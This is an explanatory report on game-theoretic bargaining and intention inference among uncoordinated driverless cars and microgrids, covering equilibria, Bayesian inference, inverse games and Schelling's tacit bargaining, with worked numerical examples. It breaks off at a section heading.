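# Bargaining and intention inference among non-coordinating agents on roads and power grids

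## Sharing a road or a power grid without coordination

Non-coordinating agents affect one another but have no common controller or agreed joint plan. Examples include driverless cars from rival companies on the same street, and privately owned generators, batteries and vehicle chargers on the same power line. Each agent's outcome depends on what the others do, so an agent that ignores its neighbours will often choose badly.

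Uncoordinated agents already share roads and power grids. Tesla and Waymo both run driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) reports that pedestrians have filmed a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab facing off. Utilities traditionally controlled the grid, but *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift towards owners who run their own energy software for their own purposes. A car's battery manager may restrict charging to make the battery last, while the garage charger tries to draw as much power as it can at a good price. The utility, meanwhile, is trying to forecast demand from the whole street.

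An agent that predicts its neighbours' behaviour and plans around it can go wrong because the neighbours are predicting too. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, describes drivers who avoid a freeway because they expect congestion, while other drivers are reasoning the same way. If enough of them stay away, the freeway is clear, and their forecast is wrong because they acted on it. Li and colleagues imagine a more dangerous case. A cautious car concludes that a nearby car is driving aggressively and reasonably responds by stopping abruptly, but a third car, which had expected the cautious one to hold its speed, has no time to react.

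### A gap wide enough for one car

Suppose two cars approach each other on a street where parked vehicles leave room for only one. Each can go or yield. The table shows the seconds each car loses, with 100 standing for a nose-to-nose meeting or a crash.

| | Car B yields | Car B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A goes** | A: 0, B: 5 | A: 100, B: 100 |
| **Car A yields** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 5, B: 0 |

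In game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, a payoff is what an agent gets from a combination of its own and everyone else's choices. A cost is a payoff with the sign reversed, so lower is better. An agent's best response is a choice that does at least as well as any other available to it, given what the others do. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, use the same two actions, yield and go, for cars at a four-way stop. In a slightly simplified form of their notation, where J is the payoff, action a* is a best response to the other car's action b if J(a*, b) ≥ J(a, b) for every available action a. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every agent's choice is a best response to the others', so no agent gains by changing its own choice alone.

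If B goes, A loses 100 by going and 5 by yielding, so A should yield. If B yields, A loses nothing by going and 10 by yielding, so A should go. The same reasoning applies to B. The two stable outcomes are therefore A going while B yields and B going while A yields. In either case, the pair loses 5 seconds in total. If both cars wait, they lose 20 seconds in total, and each would do better to move, provided that the other does not move at the same moment.

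The table is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two cars leaves it unchanged. Any argument from its entries that A should go first therefore applies equally to B, so choosing between the stable outcomes requires something from outside the table. A may have arrived earlier, B may have flashed its headlights, or local custom may favour the car going uphill.

Im, Fotiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction*, describe the equilibrium selection problem, in which agents need to settle on the same equilibrium when several exist. In their example, aircraft converge on one waypoint. Several landing orders would keep the aircraft safely apart, and the operators may disagree about which is best, but the danger comes from aircraft following different orders at once. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a starker example,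 in which a self-driving car approaches a father and daughter who want to cross the street. The car can keep its speed while they wait, or stop while they cross, and both outcomes are equilibria. If the car keeps its speed and the family crosses anyway, the payoffs drop to −50 for the car and −100 for the family.

The narrow gap has a third equilibrium, in which each car chooses at random. For this to be stable, each car must go with a probability q that gives the other the same average loss whether it goes or yields. A car loses 100q seconds on average by going and 5q + 10(1 − q) by yielding. These are equal when q is 2/21, or about 9.5%. Both cars then wait in roughly 82% of encounters and both go in just under 1%. Each loses about 9.5 seconds on average, more than the 5 seconds it would lose by yielding every time to a car that always goes.

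That 9.5% is also a threshold. A should yield if it estimates a higher chance that B will go. A real crash is far worse than losing 100 seconds, so the true threshold is lower. If a crash counts as a loss of 10,000 seconds, the threshold falls to about one in a thousand. Two careful cars in doubt will therefore both yield. The result is a deadlock, in which every agent waits for another to move. Liu and colleagues describe a "freezing vehicle symptom" of this kind, which can arise when a car works through a separate two-player game against each neighbour and then adopts the most cautious answer.

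One design for the four-way stop breaks ties by building the rule that the first to arrive goes first into the payoffs. The car recalculates every few milliseconds, and a final safety check replaces an unsafe answer with "yield". This is sensible engineering for one car, but that car must assign its neighbour's payoffs as well as its own, and a rival company's software may assign them differently.

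The difficulty is private information, meaning what an agent knows about its own costs, values or plans that others cannot see. Suppose B is a loaded truck that would lose 150 seconds by stopping. Going is then B's best response whatever A does, so the tie disappears, with B going and A yielding. But A can act on this only if it knows how much time B would lose, and A may not be able to tell from the front whether a truck can stop easily.

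### Objectives, intentions and forecasts

Alcorn and Hammad (2025), in *Situational Awareness for Safe and Robust Multi-Agent Interactions Under Uncertainty*, ask how to determine the intentions of non-coordinating agents. The answer depends on distinguishing objectives, intentions and forecasts of movement. An objective is what an agent is trying to achieve, written as a payoff or cost it optimises. An intention is what the agent means to do next to achieve that objective, such as yielding or going first. A forecast of movement estimates where the agent will be at a later time.

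Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020), in *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms*, sorted 200 models of driver behaviour along nearly these lines. Their "trait estimation" covers more than inferring a driver's objective, since it includes preferences, skill, style and conditions such as fatigue. "Intention estimation" infers what the driver means to do in the immediate future, often as a probability for each of a few manoeuvres. Traits and intentions both belong to what they call the driver's internal state, which nobody can observe directly. "Motion prediction" forecasts physical states, such as position and speed, which can be checked with a good sensor a few seconds later.

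At the gap, each car minimises its own delay using the same table, but they can get through only if their intentions differ. An accurate forecast of a car's movement does not reveal its intention. A car that will be moving slowly in two seconds may be yielding, or its software may be checking for a cyclist before it goes. B's future position also depends partly on what A does now, so A needs to know how B would respond to each of A's options, which a single predicted path for B does not show.

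Li and colleagues criticise game theory for assuming fixed payoffs, since the software in cars and energy systems keeps learning after its release and its objectives may change. The objection is fair, but changing payoffs mostly make the problem harder for the agents at the gap, who cannot identify the right outcome even when payoffs are fixed.

### Two microgrids on one line

A microgrid is a local group of generators, batteries and loads that can manage its own power and trade with others. In an invented example, two microgrids share a line on a sunny afternoon. The seller has 10 kilowatt-hours more than it needs, and the buyer is 10 short. Both can also trade with the utility, which buys power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and sells it at 30. It is realistic for the utility's buying price to be lower than its selling price. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Low-Carbon P2P Energy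 Trading among Self-Interested Microgrids* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes that the utility pays no more for surplus power than it charges for supply.

If the microgrids do not trade, the seller earns $1 from the utility and the buyer pays the utility $3. These no-agreement outcomes are their disagreement point. Trading directly avoids the utility's $2 margin, and this total gain over the disagreement point is called the surplus. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, each side gains $1. At 12 cents, the seller gains $0.20 and the buyer gains $1.80. Any price between 10 and 30 cents leaves both better off, but the seller prefers a higher price and the buyer a lower one.

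The buyer and seller must each still guess at the other's position. In the market that Ren and colleagues simulate, a microgrid submits a price and a quantity based on its own stored energy, its own forecasts and a general signal of supply and demand. A matched pair trades at the average of its two prices, so the best price to ask depends on a bid that the seller has not seen. If the buyer bids 28 cents, a seller asking 12 receives 20, while a seller asking 26 receives 27. A seller asking 29 does not match with that buyer and, if it finds no other, sells to the utility at 10.

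Private information can also remove the surplus. The seller may have room in its battery and expect to need the power that evening, which might make it worth 25 cents to keep. The buyer may be able to put off some car charging until night and so value the power now at only 22 cents. No price suits both, so they should not trade. But the buyer can't tell whether a seller that refuses anything under 25 cents has a use for the power or is holding out for a higher price.

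*Real-Time Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading for Multi-Microgrids* (2025) describes a different market design, in which an operator announces a price between the utility's two tariffs and each microgrid chooses only a quantity. A new round starts every five minutes. The microgrids no longer bid against each other on price, but the operator still has to find a price at which the quantities balance.

Ren and colleagues leave the physical limits of the power lines out of their model. Microgrids on a real line affect each other through these limits even when they never trade, because two batteries charging at the same time draw on the same capacity.

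### Miscoordination and conflict

Agents can fail to work together because they cannot match their actions or because they want different things. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "miscoordination" only for the first case, where agents share an objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. By their strict test, members of a team that wins or loses together share an objective, but two agents that both want a prize only one can win do not.

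An experiment in the same work shows how such agents can fail. The researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. When paired in 40 simulated scenes, the specialised models failed to clear a path in 31, compared with 2 for untrained copies. GPT-3.5 is an old model that is not used for driving, but the failures arose because the two copies had learned workable but incompatible conventions, not because the model lacked ability.

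Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for cases where agents' objectives differ but are not completely opposed. They define it as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning at least one agent could do better without another doing worse. The microgrids are in conflict in this sense if they haggle over the $2 until the afternoon ends and then both deal with the utility.

The narrow gap is harder to classify. It strictly meets the definition of conflict, since each car would rather go first, and two waiting cars are off the frontier because either stable outcome would be better for both. Yet Hammond and colleagues treat two self-driving cars on one road as having nearly identical goals, because a collision would hurt both far more than getting ahead would help either. The table supports this view, since yielding is 5 seconds worse than going first, while a crash is 95 seconds worse than yielding.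 Even if yielding lost no time, the cars would still have to settle on the same order.

Most encounters on roads and grids are mixed in this way. The parties share an interest in avoiding a crash, an overload or a wasted trade, but their interests conflict over who bears the delay or keeps the money. Hammond and colleagues say that virtually all strategic interactions of interest outside the laboratory have mixed motives. The balance between shared and conflicting interests affects how much communication can achieve. Where goals are identical, one agent can announce its plan and the others can safely believe it. But a car competing for a gap has a reason to announce "I am going first" whether or not it would back down. Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to ease as agents become more capable, while conflict could get worse, since a more capable agent is also better at pursuing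 its own interests.

### Four answers

There are four main proposals for supplying the tie-breaker that the payoffs lack. One is intention inference, estimating another agent's intention or objective from its behaviour. For example, if B slows, A concludes that B will yield, so A goes. A microgrid might similarly infer a neighbour's intentions from its past bids.

Supporters of tacit bargaining think this treats the car too much as a passive observer. In tacit bargaining, agents settle who gives way through moves and signals, without offers or a binding agreement. When A edges into the gap, it gives B evidence of its intentions. It also makes going more dangerous for B, which changes B's best response.

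Others propose that the agents negotiate openly through a protocol, an agreed procedure for making and accepting offers. Cars could use V2X (radio messages between vehicles or between vehicles and roadside equipment), and microgrids could use an auction. The last proposal is to use fixed rules, such as "first to arrive goes first" or a set price for shared power, so that no agent has to guess what the others want.

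The disagreement is partly about whether behaviour reveals intention. Inference depends on this, and so does tacit bargaining, since a signal is useless if the other side misreads it. A protocol avoids that problem, but agents with private information may not reach good agreements when each gains by overstating its case. Rules are easier for the agents, but whoever writes them has to cover the situations that arise, and both cars have to follow the same rules.

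## The case for inferring intentions from behaviour

An agent's objective is hidden, but it shapes the agent's actions, so those actions are evidence of it. Supporters of intention inference argue that a car needs to learn only enough about another car's objective to choose between going and yielding, and that seeing the other car brake for a second or two may be enough.

In the doctoral dissertation *Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction*, Peters (2026) asks the reader to imagine an unsignalised intersection in a foreign country with unfamiliar traffic laws and driving habits. Most drivers would cope by being cautious at first, while they worked out where the others were heading, how fast they could go and whether they had noticed the newcomer. Peters wants robots to do the same among agents with whom they have no explicit communication and no established trust. Much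 of the view's appeal is that inference requires no radio standard, agreed protocol or other cooperation from the other company. It can work on human drivers as well as on rival software.

The dissertation argues against two common simplifications. Many planners predict the others' paths and then plan around them, as if the others would not react to the robot. More advanced planners choose everyone's movements together by minimising one total cost. This accounts for reactions but assumes that everyone shares an objective, so it cannot represent a driver who blocks or nudges another. A game allows each agent its own objective, but someone has to supply those objectives, and one way to get them is to infer them from behaviour.

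### Two taps on the brake

The basic method has four steps. The agent lists hypotheses about what the other means to do, predicts how the other would behave under each, updates its beliefs when it sees what the other does, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. The update follows Bayes' rule. If P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before the observation and P(a | h) is the probability of seeing action a if h is true, the new probability is

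P(h | a) = P(a | h) P(h) / Σ P(a | h′) P(h′),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses on the list.

Suppose car A, at the narrow gap, initially thinks B is equally likely to yield or go. In any short interval, a car that means to yield brakes with probability 0.8. A car that means to go brakes with probability 0.2, perhaps to check for a cyclist. When A sees B brake, the probability that B will go falls from 0.5 to (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5), which is 0.2. Going is worthwhile for A only if this probability is below 2/21, or about 9.5%, so A waits. If B brakes again, the probability falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64), which is 1/17 or about 5.9%, so A goes.

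The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Each interval in which B brakes multiplies the odds that B will yield by four, from even to 4 to 1 and then 16 to 1. An interval without braking divides the odds by four. A needs odds of 9.5 to 1, so B has to brake twice in a row. If a crash counts as a loss of 10,000 seconds instead of 100, A needs odds of about 1,000 to 1, and B has to brake five times in a row.

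The reasoning so far treats each recorded braking as new evidence, which it may not be. A car that samples its surroundings ten times a second will record one press of another driver's brake pedal many times. If it counts each record as separate evidence, its estimate of that driver's intention will be nearly certain within half a second. In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a driving model to recordings made at that rate. The model's errors in successive samples had a median correlation of 0.96, so each new sample added very little information.

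Waiting for better evidence can reduce expected losses. After B brakes once, A expects to lose 9 seconds by yielding and 20 by going. Suppose A can watch for one more interval before deciding. There is a 68% chance that B brakes again, in which case A goes, and a 32% chance that it does not, in which case A yields. A's expected loss is then 6.4 seconds, so waiting is worthwhile if it takes less than 2.6 seconds. Peters uses this idea in what he calls contingency games. The robot plans one opening stretch of movement followed by a separate branch for each hypothesis, and it estimates when it will know enough to choose a branch. In simulated driving, this was as safe as planning as if the uncertainty would never be resolved, and more efficient.

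### Predicting what each intention would produce

The probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 are invented. A working system needs a model of how intentions lead to actions. Assuming a perfectly rational driver is a poor choice, because such a driver takes the best action with probability 1. A single unexpected tap on the brake would then reduce the probability of the true hypothesis to zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it again.

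*Diversity in Action* (Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2020) uses a less strict model, in which people usually, but not always, do what is best for them. The probability of an action with expected cost J is proportional to exp(−J/T), where a larger T means more erratic behaviour. Suppose that braking is 5 seconds better than not braking for a driver who means to yield, and 5 seconds worse for one who means to go. Setting T to 3.6 seconds then gives the braking probabilities in the example, 0.8 and 0.2. As T approaches zero, the driver becomes perfectly rational.

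*Intention Communication and Hypothesis Likelihood in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (Chahine, Firoozi and colleagues, 2022) applies the four steps to whole trajectories. In its simulations, cars broadcast their objectives to one another by radio, but one car's broadcast may be false. A receiving car treats the broadcast objective and a few alternatives as candidates for that car's true objective. It solves the game once for each candidate to predict every vehicle's path, and after a few steps it measures each prediction's error against the actual paths. It then gives each candidate a weight inversely proportional to that error, blends these weights with its earlier ones at a fixed rate γ, and plans with the candidate that has the highest weight.

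Suppose a car starts by giving a weight of 1 to a broadcast that the car ahead will move over. The broadcast's prediction then has four times the error of the alternative, so the latest weights are 0.2 and 0.8. With γ at 0.6, the weight on the broadcast falls from 1 to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.52. After another round like this it is 0.33, and the car changes its plan. Chahine and colleagues call this a Bayesian filter, but the blending usefully departs from Bayes' rule, under which a weight that started at 1 could never fall.

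They tested the filter on 100 simulated lane merges in which the car already in the lane falsely announced that it would make room. When the merging car relied on the broadcast alone, 16% of the merges were risky, meaning two vehicles came within 30% of the collision distance. The filter reduced this to 1%. However, the list has to contain something close to the truth. In another 100 merges, the car in the lane did intend to make room. When the merging car could choose only between the two alternatives, neither of which was right, 4% of the merges were risky and 2% ended in a crash.

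The results are encouraging for driving because drivers often have only a few plausible intentions, such as changing lanes or staying put. But the test conditions were favourable, since every simulated vehicle ran the same planner and so predicted the others using the model they actually drove with. Chahine and colleagues found that the filter should settle before the vehicles begin to interact, both to leave time to react and because avoiding each other changes the movements from which the vehicles infer intentions.

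### A grid world in which nobody reacts

An agent can also learn to predict another agent's movements directly, without a list of possible intentions. Alcorn and Hammad tested this in a simulated square grid with sides of 15 to 100 units, where two agents travel between random points, one square at a time. The learning agent sees only within an observation radius, which the experimenters set between 0 and 7 units. It takes the shortest route until it sees the other agent, then switches to a strategy that weighs progress against the risk of collision. If an obstacle hides the other agent, a neural network trained on past movements predicts where that agent will go next.

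The network predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction back in to make the next, so its errors build up. Alcorn and Hammad define risk as the sum of each bad event's probability multiplied by its severity. Their predictions stayed within the maximum acceptable risk for seven steps.

But the other agent follows a fixed policy and never reacts to the learner, so the two do not bargain. The network forecasts movement, which is simpler than working out whether another agent would give way. It is also unclear how much seeing the other agent helped. Travel times and collisions stayed roughly constant across all observation radii, including zero, while memory and processor use tended to rise with the radius. Grid size mattered much more, because two agents in a large grid seldom meet. The study shows how an agent might decide how long to trust a forecast, but it does not test the harder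 claim that inference can settle who goes first.

### What does the other car think I want?

On a real street, B is also trying to infer A's intentions, and acts on what it believes about A. Ren, Elliott and colleagues (2019), in *How Shall I Drive?*, show how A can go wrong by ignoring this. In their simulated intersection, each car's objective is a sum of safety and progress, with progress weighted 1 for a cautious car and 1,000 for an aggressive one. A is cautious and B is aggressive, but neither knows this about the other. The table gives the equilibrium moves at one moment, where 0 means stopping and 5 is the fastest option.

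| What B believes A to be | What B is | A's expected move | B's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | Aggressive | 0 | 5 |
| Aggressive | Cautious | 5 | 0 |
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 1 | 1 |

A sees B make a move of 1. If A assumes B knows that A is cautious, only the top two rows are possible. The observed 1 is closer to 0 than to 5, so A wrongly concludes that B is cautious. If A allows that B may be mistaken about A, the bottom row fits exactly: B is aggressive, and is creeping forward because it thinks A is aggressive too. In the simulation, the car that made the false assumption kept switching between high and low speeds until it backed away at step 37. The car that inferred both the other car's intention and that car's belief about it, an approach Ren and colleagues call empathetic, stopped before entering the intersection.

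Wang, Ren and colleagues measured the benefit of joint inference in a later version of this work, *Enabling Courteous Vehicle Interactions through Game-based and Dynamics-aware Intent Inference*. They simulated 50 encounters for each pairing of cautious and aggressive cars. When both cars were cautious, joint inference assigned an average probability of 73% to the other car's true objective, compared with 53% without it. The other three pairings showed no statistically significant difference. A plausible reason is that an aggressive car that rushes through an intersection reveals its objective whatever it believes about the other car. The one positive result had a p-value of 0.034, which would not remain significant after a standard correction for four tests.

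The assumption that drivers are perfectly rational also caused problems in these simulations. The cars did not always choose the equilibrium moves their opponents expected, so the probability of the true objective sometimes fell to zero. When every candidate objective had been ruled out this way, the program reset the probabilities to equal values and started again.

### Inverse games

A list of two or three intentions cannot represent a driver who is somewhat impatient. Many researchers therefore describe an objective by weights that can take any value, and estimate the weights. An inverse game is the problem of finding the objectives that best explain the observed behaviour of interacting agents.

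For example, suppose cars A and B meet on a street just wide enough for them to pass if they move over. The ideal gap for both is 2 metres. A moves over by u_A metres and B by u_B, so the gap falls short of the ideal by s = 2 − u_A − u_B. A minimises θ_A s² + u_A², where θ_A is the weight it puts on clearance relative to the trouble of moving over. B minimises θ_B s² + u_B², where θ_B is its own weight. At the Nash equilibrium, the derivative of each expression with respect to that car's own movement is zero, which gives u_A = θ_A s and u_B = θ_B s.

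An observer sees A move over by 0.4 metres and B by 0.8. The shortfall is 0.8 metres, so θ_A is 0.5 and θ_B is 1, which means B cares twice as much about clearance as A does. The observer can now predict what B would do in new situations. If A stayed put, B's best response would be to move over by 1 metre, and if A moved over by 1 metre, B would move by 0.5. A model in which the cars minimise their total cost as a team predicts that both move the same distance, whatever the weights, so it cannot explain these moves.

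Peters gives the standard form for whole trajectories. Let y be the observations, which may be noisy and incomplete, x the true positions and speeds, u the steering and acceleration, and θ the unknown weights of all the agents. The inverse game is then

maximise p(y | x, u) over θ, x and u,

subject to (x, u) being a Nash equilibrium of the game with weights θ.

The method searches for objectives whose equilibrium would have produced something close to the observed paths. If the sensor errors follow a normal distribution, this means minimising the squared distance between the observed and predicted paths, weighted by the reliability of each measurement. An equilibrium is hard to handle as a constraint, so Peters replaces it with conditions like the two derivatives in the example, one set for each agent. These conditions guarantee only that no agent would gain from a small change to its own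 plan.

Multiplying all of an agent's weights by ten doesn't change its behaviour, so the data determine only their ratios. If all the weights were zero, every path would be equally good and would count as an equilibrium, so the model would fit any behaviour. Peters therefore keeps the weights above a minimum and makes them add up to one. He estimates the true paths at the same time as the weights, using the equilibrium condition to fill in movements that the sensors missed. The method can update the weights during an encounter as new observations arrive, and a version of it has run on mobile robots moving among pedestrians.

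Yes-or-no decisions reveal less than continuous movements. When B yields to a car that is already going, an observer learns only that B considers a crash worse than losing 5 seconds, which the observer could already have assumed. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) therefore uses many decisions by pairs of agents that can each go or wait. It generates decisions from a game with known weights, checks whether several estimation methods recover those weights, and then repeats the test in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator.

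In the equilibrium described above, agents commit to a whole sequence of movements in advance. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, instead use a feedback equilibrium, in which each agent has a policy for responding to whatever situation develops. This is closer to how people drive, but harder to compute. Their neural network estimates the weights from recent movements and a map, and they tested the system in simulation and on robots.

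A more serious worry is that an inverse game returns a single best estimate. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that has entered an intersection but not yet begun to turn. Going straight may fit its path slightly better than turning left, and a planner that keeps only the best fit will act as though the left turn were impossible, while an experienced driver would remain wary of it. The paper's system assigns probabilities to a range of possible objectives, using the same kind of Bayesian reasoning as the narrow gap example.

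It also uses camera images, since a turn signal or the type of vehicle can give clues about intentions before the car's movement does. The researchers trained it on recorded interactions without labels for the agents' true objectives, which nobody would have for real traffic. In simulation, it led to safer decisions than the single-estimate method with no loss of efficiency.

### Courtesy as a weight

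Drivers differ in how willing they are to wave others through. A driver's social value orientation is the weight they put on others' welfare relative to their own. Researchers often write it as an angle φ, so that the driver minimises cos φ times their own cost plus sin φ times the other driver's. At 0° the driver is purely selfish, and at 45° they weigh both costs equally.

Seferlis's master's thesis, *Game-Theoretic Intention-Aware Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), treats this orientation as the hidden intention. The car begins with a range of possible values for each nearby driver and updates their probabilities as the driver moves. In simulated highway merges and uncontrolled intersections, this method predicted other drivers' behaviour better than methods that ignored the uncertainty, with an average error approaching zero. Simulated drivers are easier to describe with a single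 number than people are, so the results may overstate how well the method would work in real traffic.

Knowing another driver's orientation does not always settle who goes first. With the costs at the narrow gap, there are two stable outcomes for any angles from 0° to 90°: A goes while B yields, or B goes while A yields. Even a very considerate driver should go if the other is waiting, because otherwise both lose time. A driver below 45° would rather go first, and one above 45° would rather the other did, so two very considerate drivers still disagree about who should go first. Inferring orientation helps most when the drivers differ. If A is selfish and B is considerate, and both know it, they both prefer that A go first.

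### Reading rivals' offers from prices

Owners of power stations have a similar problem. In a typical wholesale market, each owner offers to supply power at a certain price without seeing rivals' offers. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers that together meet demand. In a market with a single price, every owner whose offer is accepted receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer.

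The operator chooses each generator's output g_i to minimise the total cost Σ c_i g_i, where c_i is that generator's offer, while meeting demand and staying within each generator's capacity. Inverse optimisation uses the chosen outputs to infer offers that would have made them the cheapest solution. If the market price is λ, an idle generator must have offered at least λ, a generator at full output must have offered λ or less, and a generator running at part of its capacity must have offered exactly λ.

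Suppose a firm and its only rival each own a 100-megawatt generator, and the firm offers its power at $30 per megawatt-hour. On a quiet night, demand is 80 megawatts and the price is $30. The firm runs alone and learns only that its rival offered power at $30 or more. The next evening, demand reaches 150 megawatts and the price is $42. The firm's generator is already running at full capacity, so the rival's offer must have set the price at $42. If the rival keeps to that offer and demand falls back to 80 megawatts the next night, the firm can ask for $41, still sell all 80 megawatts, and earn an extra $880 an hour.

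The firm has found the rival's offer, which may be well above the rival's cost. A rival with a cost of $25 might ask for $42 for the same reason that the firm is about to ask for $41. To infer the cost, the firm would have to assume that the rival's offer was a best response to everyone else's, which makes the problem an inverse game. With many generators, each price reveals only the offer that set it and limits what the others could be. More hours of data tighten those limits, as long as the rivals do not change their offers. A congested line makes the inference harder still, because prices may then differ from place to place.

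Microgrids can do this too. In the simulated market described earlier, where trades happen at the average of the seller's asking price and the buyer's bid, a seller that asked for 12 cents and received 20 can work out that the buyer bid 28, and can ask for more next time. But the seller still does not know the most the buyer would have paid.

### Results from real traffic

Much of the evidence for inference comes from simulations, in which the researchers decide what the drivers want. Khakpour and colleagues instead used recordings of real traffic at four intersections in Washington, D.C. They modelled each encounter as a game in which every driver balances speed, lane-keeping, comfort and distance from other vehicles. For each of 819 vehicles, they searched for the ten values, mostly weights, that brought the game's equilibrium closest to the recorded paths. The resulting paths differed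 from the recorded ones by an average of 1.00 metre. However, the researchers fitted the model to past encounters and supplied each vehicle's destination and arrival time, so the result does not show that a car could infer the weights while driving.

Prediction is a better test. The researchers held back 96 vehicles and gave the model only their starting positions, speeds and routes. The model had no weights fitted to these drivers, so it used the average weights of drivers making the same turn at the same type of intersection. Over periods averaging 8.4 seconds, its mean error was 7.42 metres. The error was 7.79 metres for a version in which each driver reacts to the others but assumes they will not react in return, and 7.91 metres for a version in which the drivers act as a team. SUMO's rule-based drivers, fitted to the same recordings, had an error of 11.69 metres. When the researchers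 also gave the models each vehicle's final position, the errors were all between 4.09 and 4.41 metres, with no significant differences.

The game had a small advantage over the version without mutual anticipation, mainly for drivers with another vehicle nearby, as the theory predicts. When the researchers repeated the comparison across the 819 vehicles, predicting each from weights fitted to others, the advantage was 0.47 metres for these drivers and 0.07 metres for the rest. This is good evidence that drivers anticipate one another while pursuing their own objectives. Individual differences also seem to matter. Allowing for each driver's reaction delay, typically about 1.3 seconds, improved the fit to that driver, but assuming an average delay for new drivers made the predictions worse.

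The recordings provided little information about the weight on avoiding conflicts with crossing traffic, one of the most important weights in the model. For 71% of the drivers tested, Khakpour and colleagues could change this weight over a wide range with almost no effect on how well the model fitted. The drivers had kept well apart, so the recordings contained few close encounters in which the weight would have mattered. When the researchers simulated closer encounters, raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 cut the share that ended in a collision from 43% to 12%.

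## The case for bargaining through action

Car B watches car A while A is trying to predict what B will do, so A's movements affect B's choice. If A slows early and stops well short of the narrow gap, B can see that it is safe to go, but if A holds its speed and takes the middle of the road, B has a good reason to yield. Supporters of tacit bargaining argue that A should choose its movements partly for these effects, instead of treating B's intention as fixed.

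### Focal points and commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling developed this view in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which deals largely with people and governments that cannot talk to each other or have little reason to believe what they hear. In an informal experiment, he asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not arranged a time or place. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Many other places would have worked as well, but the booth was what Schelling called a focal point, an outcome that stands out enough for each side to expect the other to choose it.

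Focal points can help even when the parties want different things. Schelling also asked people to imagine choosing heads or tails without consulting a partner. Two heads would pay one player $3 and the other $2, two tails would reverse the amounts, and a mismatch would pay nothing. About 70% on each side chose heads, even though one side would have earned more from two tails. Similarly, the focal point for two cars might be that the one nearer the gap goes first. For the two microgrids, 20 cents stands out as halfway between the utility's two prices. But both sides have to notice the same focal point, and rival companies' programs may lack the shared background that made Grand Central an obvious choice.

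Schelling's other main idea was commitment, in which a party gains by giving up some of its options. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. At the narrow gap, B's best response would be to yield if B knew that A could not. For this to work, B must see the commitment, believe that A cannot reverse it, and still be free to yield.

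A microgrid could also commit to a price limit. Suppose the seller installs software that rejects any price below 28 cents, and proves this to the buyer. The buyer still saves 2 cents per kilowatt-hour at that price, so it agrees, and the seller takes $1.80 of the $2 surplus. If the buyer has already installed software that rejects any price above 12 cents, they cannot trade, and neither gets any of the surplus.

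### Leaving it to chance

If nothing distinguishes the two cars and neither can commit, the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is the random one, where each car goes with probability q = 2/21. If the crash penalty is C seconds per car instead of 100, q is 10/(C + 5).

| Outcome | Probability | Seconds lost by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| One goes, one yields | 17.2% | 5 |
| Both yield | 81.9% | 20 |
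| Both go | 0.9% | 200 |

The pair loses 19 seconds on average, of which more than 16 come from both cars waiting. The equilibrium is also hard to believe as a description of drivers. Each car's probability of going has to keep the other car indifferent between going and waiting, so it depends on the other car's payoffs. If a crash became ten times worse for A alone, A would go as often as before, while B would go only about 1% of the time.

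The table also assumes that the encounter ends after one choice, but two cars that both wait are still facing each other 10 seconds later. If they then face the same choice again, a car that yields loses an average of 5q + (1 − q)(10 + 100q) seconds, because a joint wait leads to another standoff, in which each car loses an average of 100q seconds. Setting this equal to 100q, the average loss from going, gives a q of about 29%. The prospect of another standoff makes both cars more likely to go. About 17% of encounters now end with both going, and each car loses 29 seconds on average. With a crash loss of 10,000 seconds, the share that ends with both going falls to 1.6%, but each car's average loss rises to more than five minutes, so almost any tie-breaker would be better.

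Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, use Sequential Chicken, a more realistic version of the game of chicken. A vehicle and a pedestrian approach a crossing point, and on every turn each chooses to go fast or slow. In equilibrium, the probability of slowing rises towards one half as they get closer. Each always has some chance of not slowing, which gives the other a reason to yield. Once one slows and the other does not, who crosses first is settled, and both go fast from then on.

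The researchers programmed a small one-person vehicle to play this way and asked 27 volunteers to cross its path 20 times each. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and the volunteers had to take small steps. Few volunteers had yielded by the time they were 4 metres from the crossing point, but nearly all had by the time they reached it, much as the model predicts. However, the best fit to the data implied that they would give up only 3 seconds to avoid a collision. Soni and Fox suggest that the volunteers were partly avoiding the discomfort of a close approach. The volunteers also knew that an operator could stop the vehicle. The study supports the model's account of when people yield, but it does not support using the model where a collision could hurt someone.

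### Waiting for the other to give up

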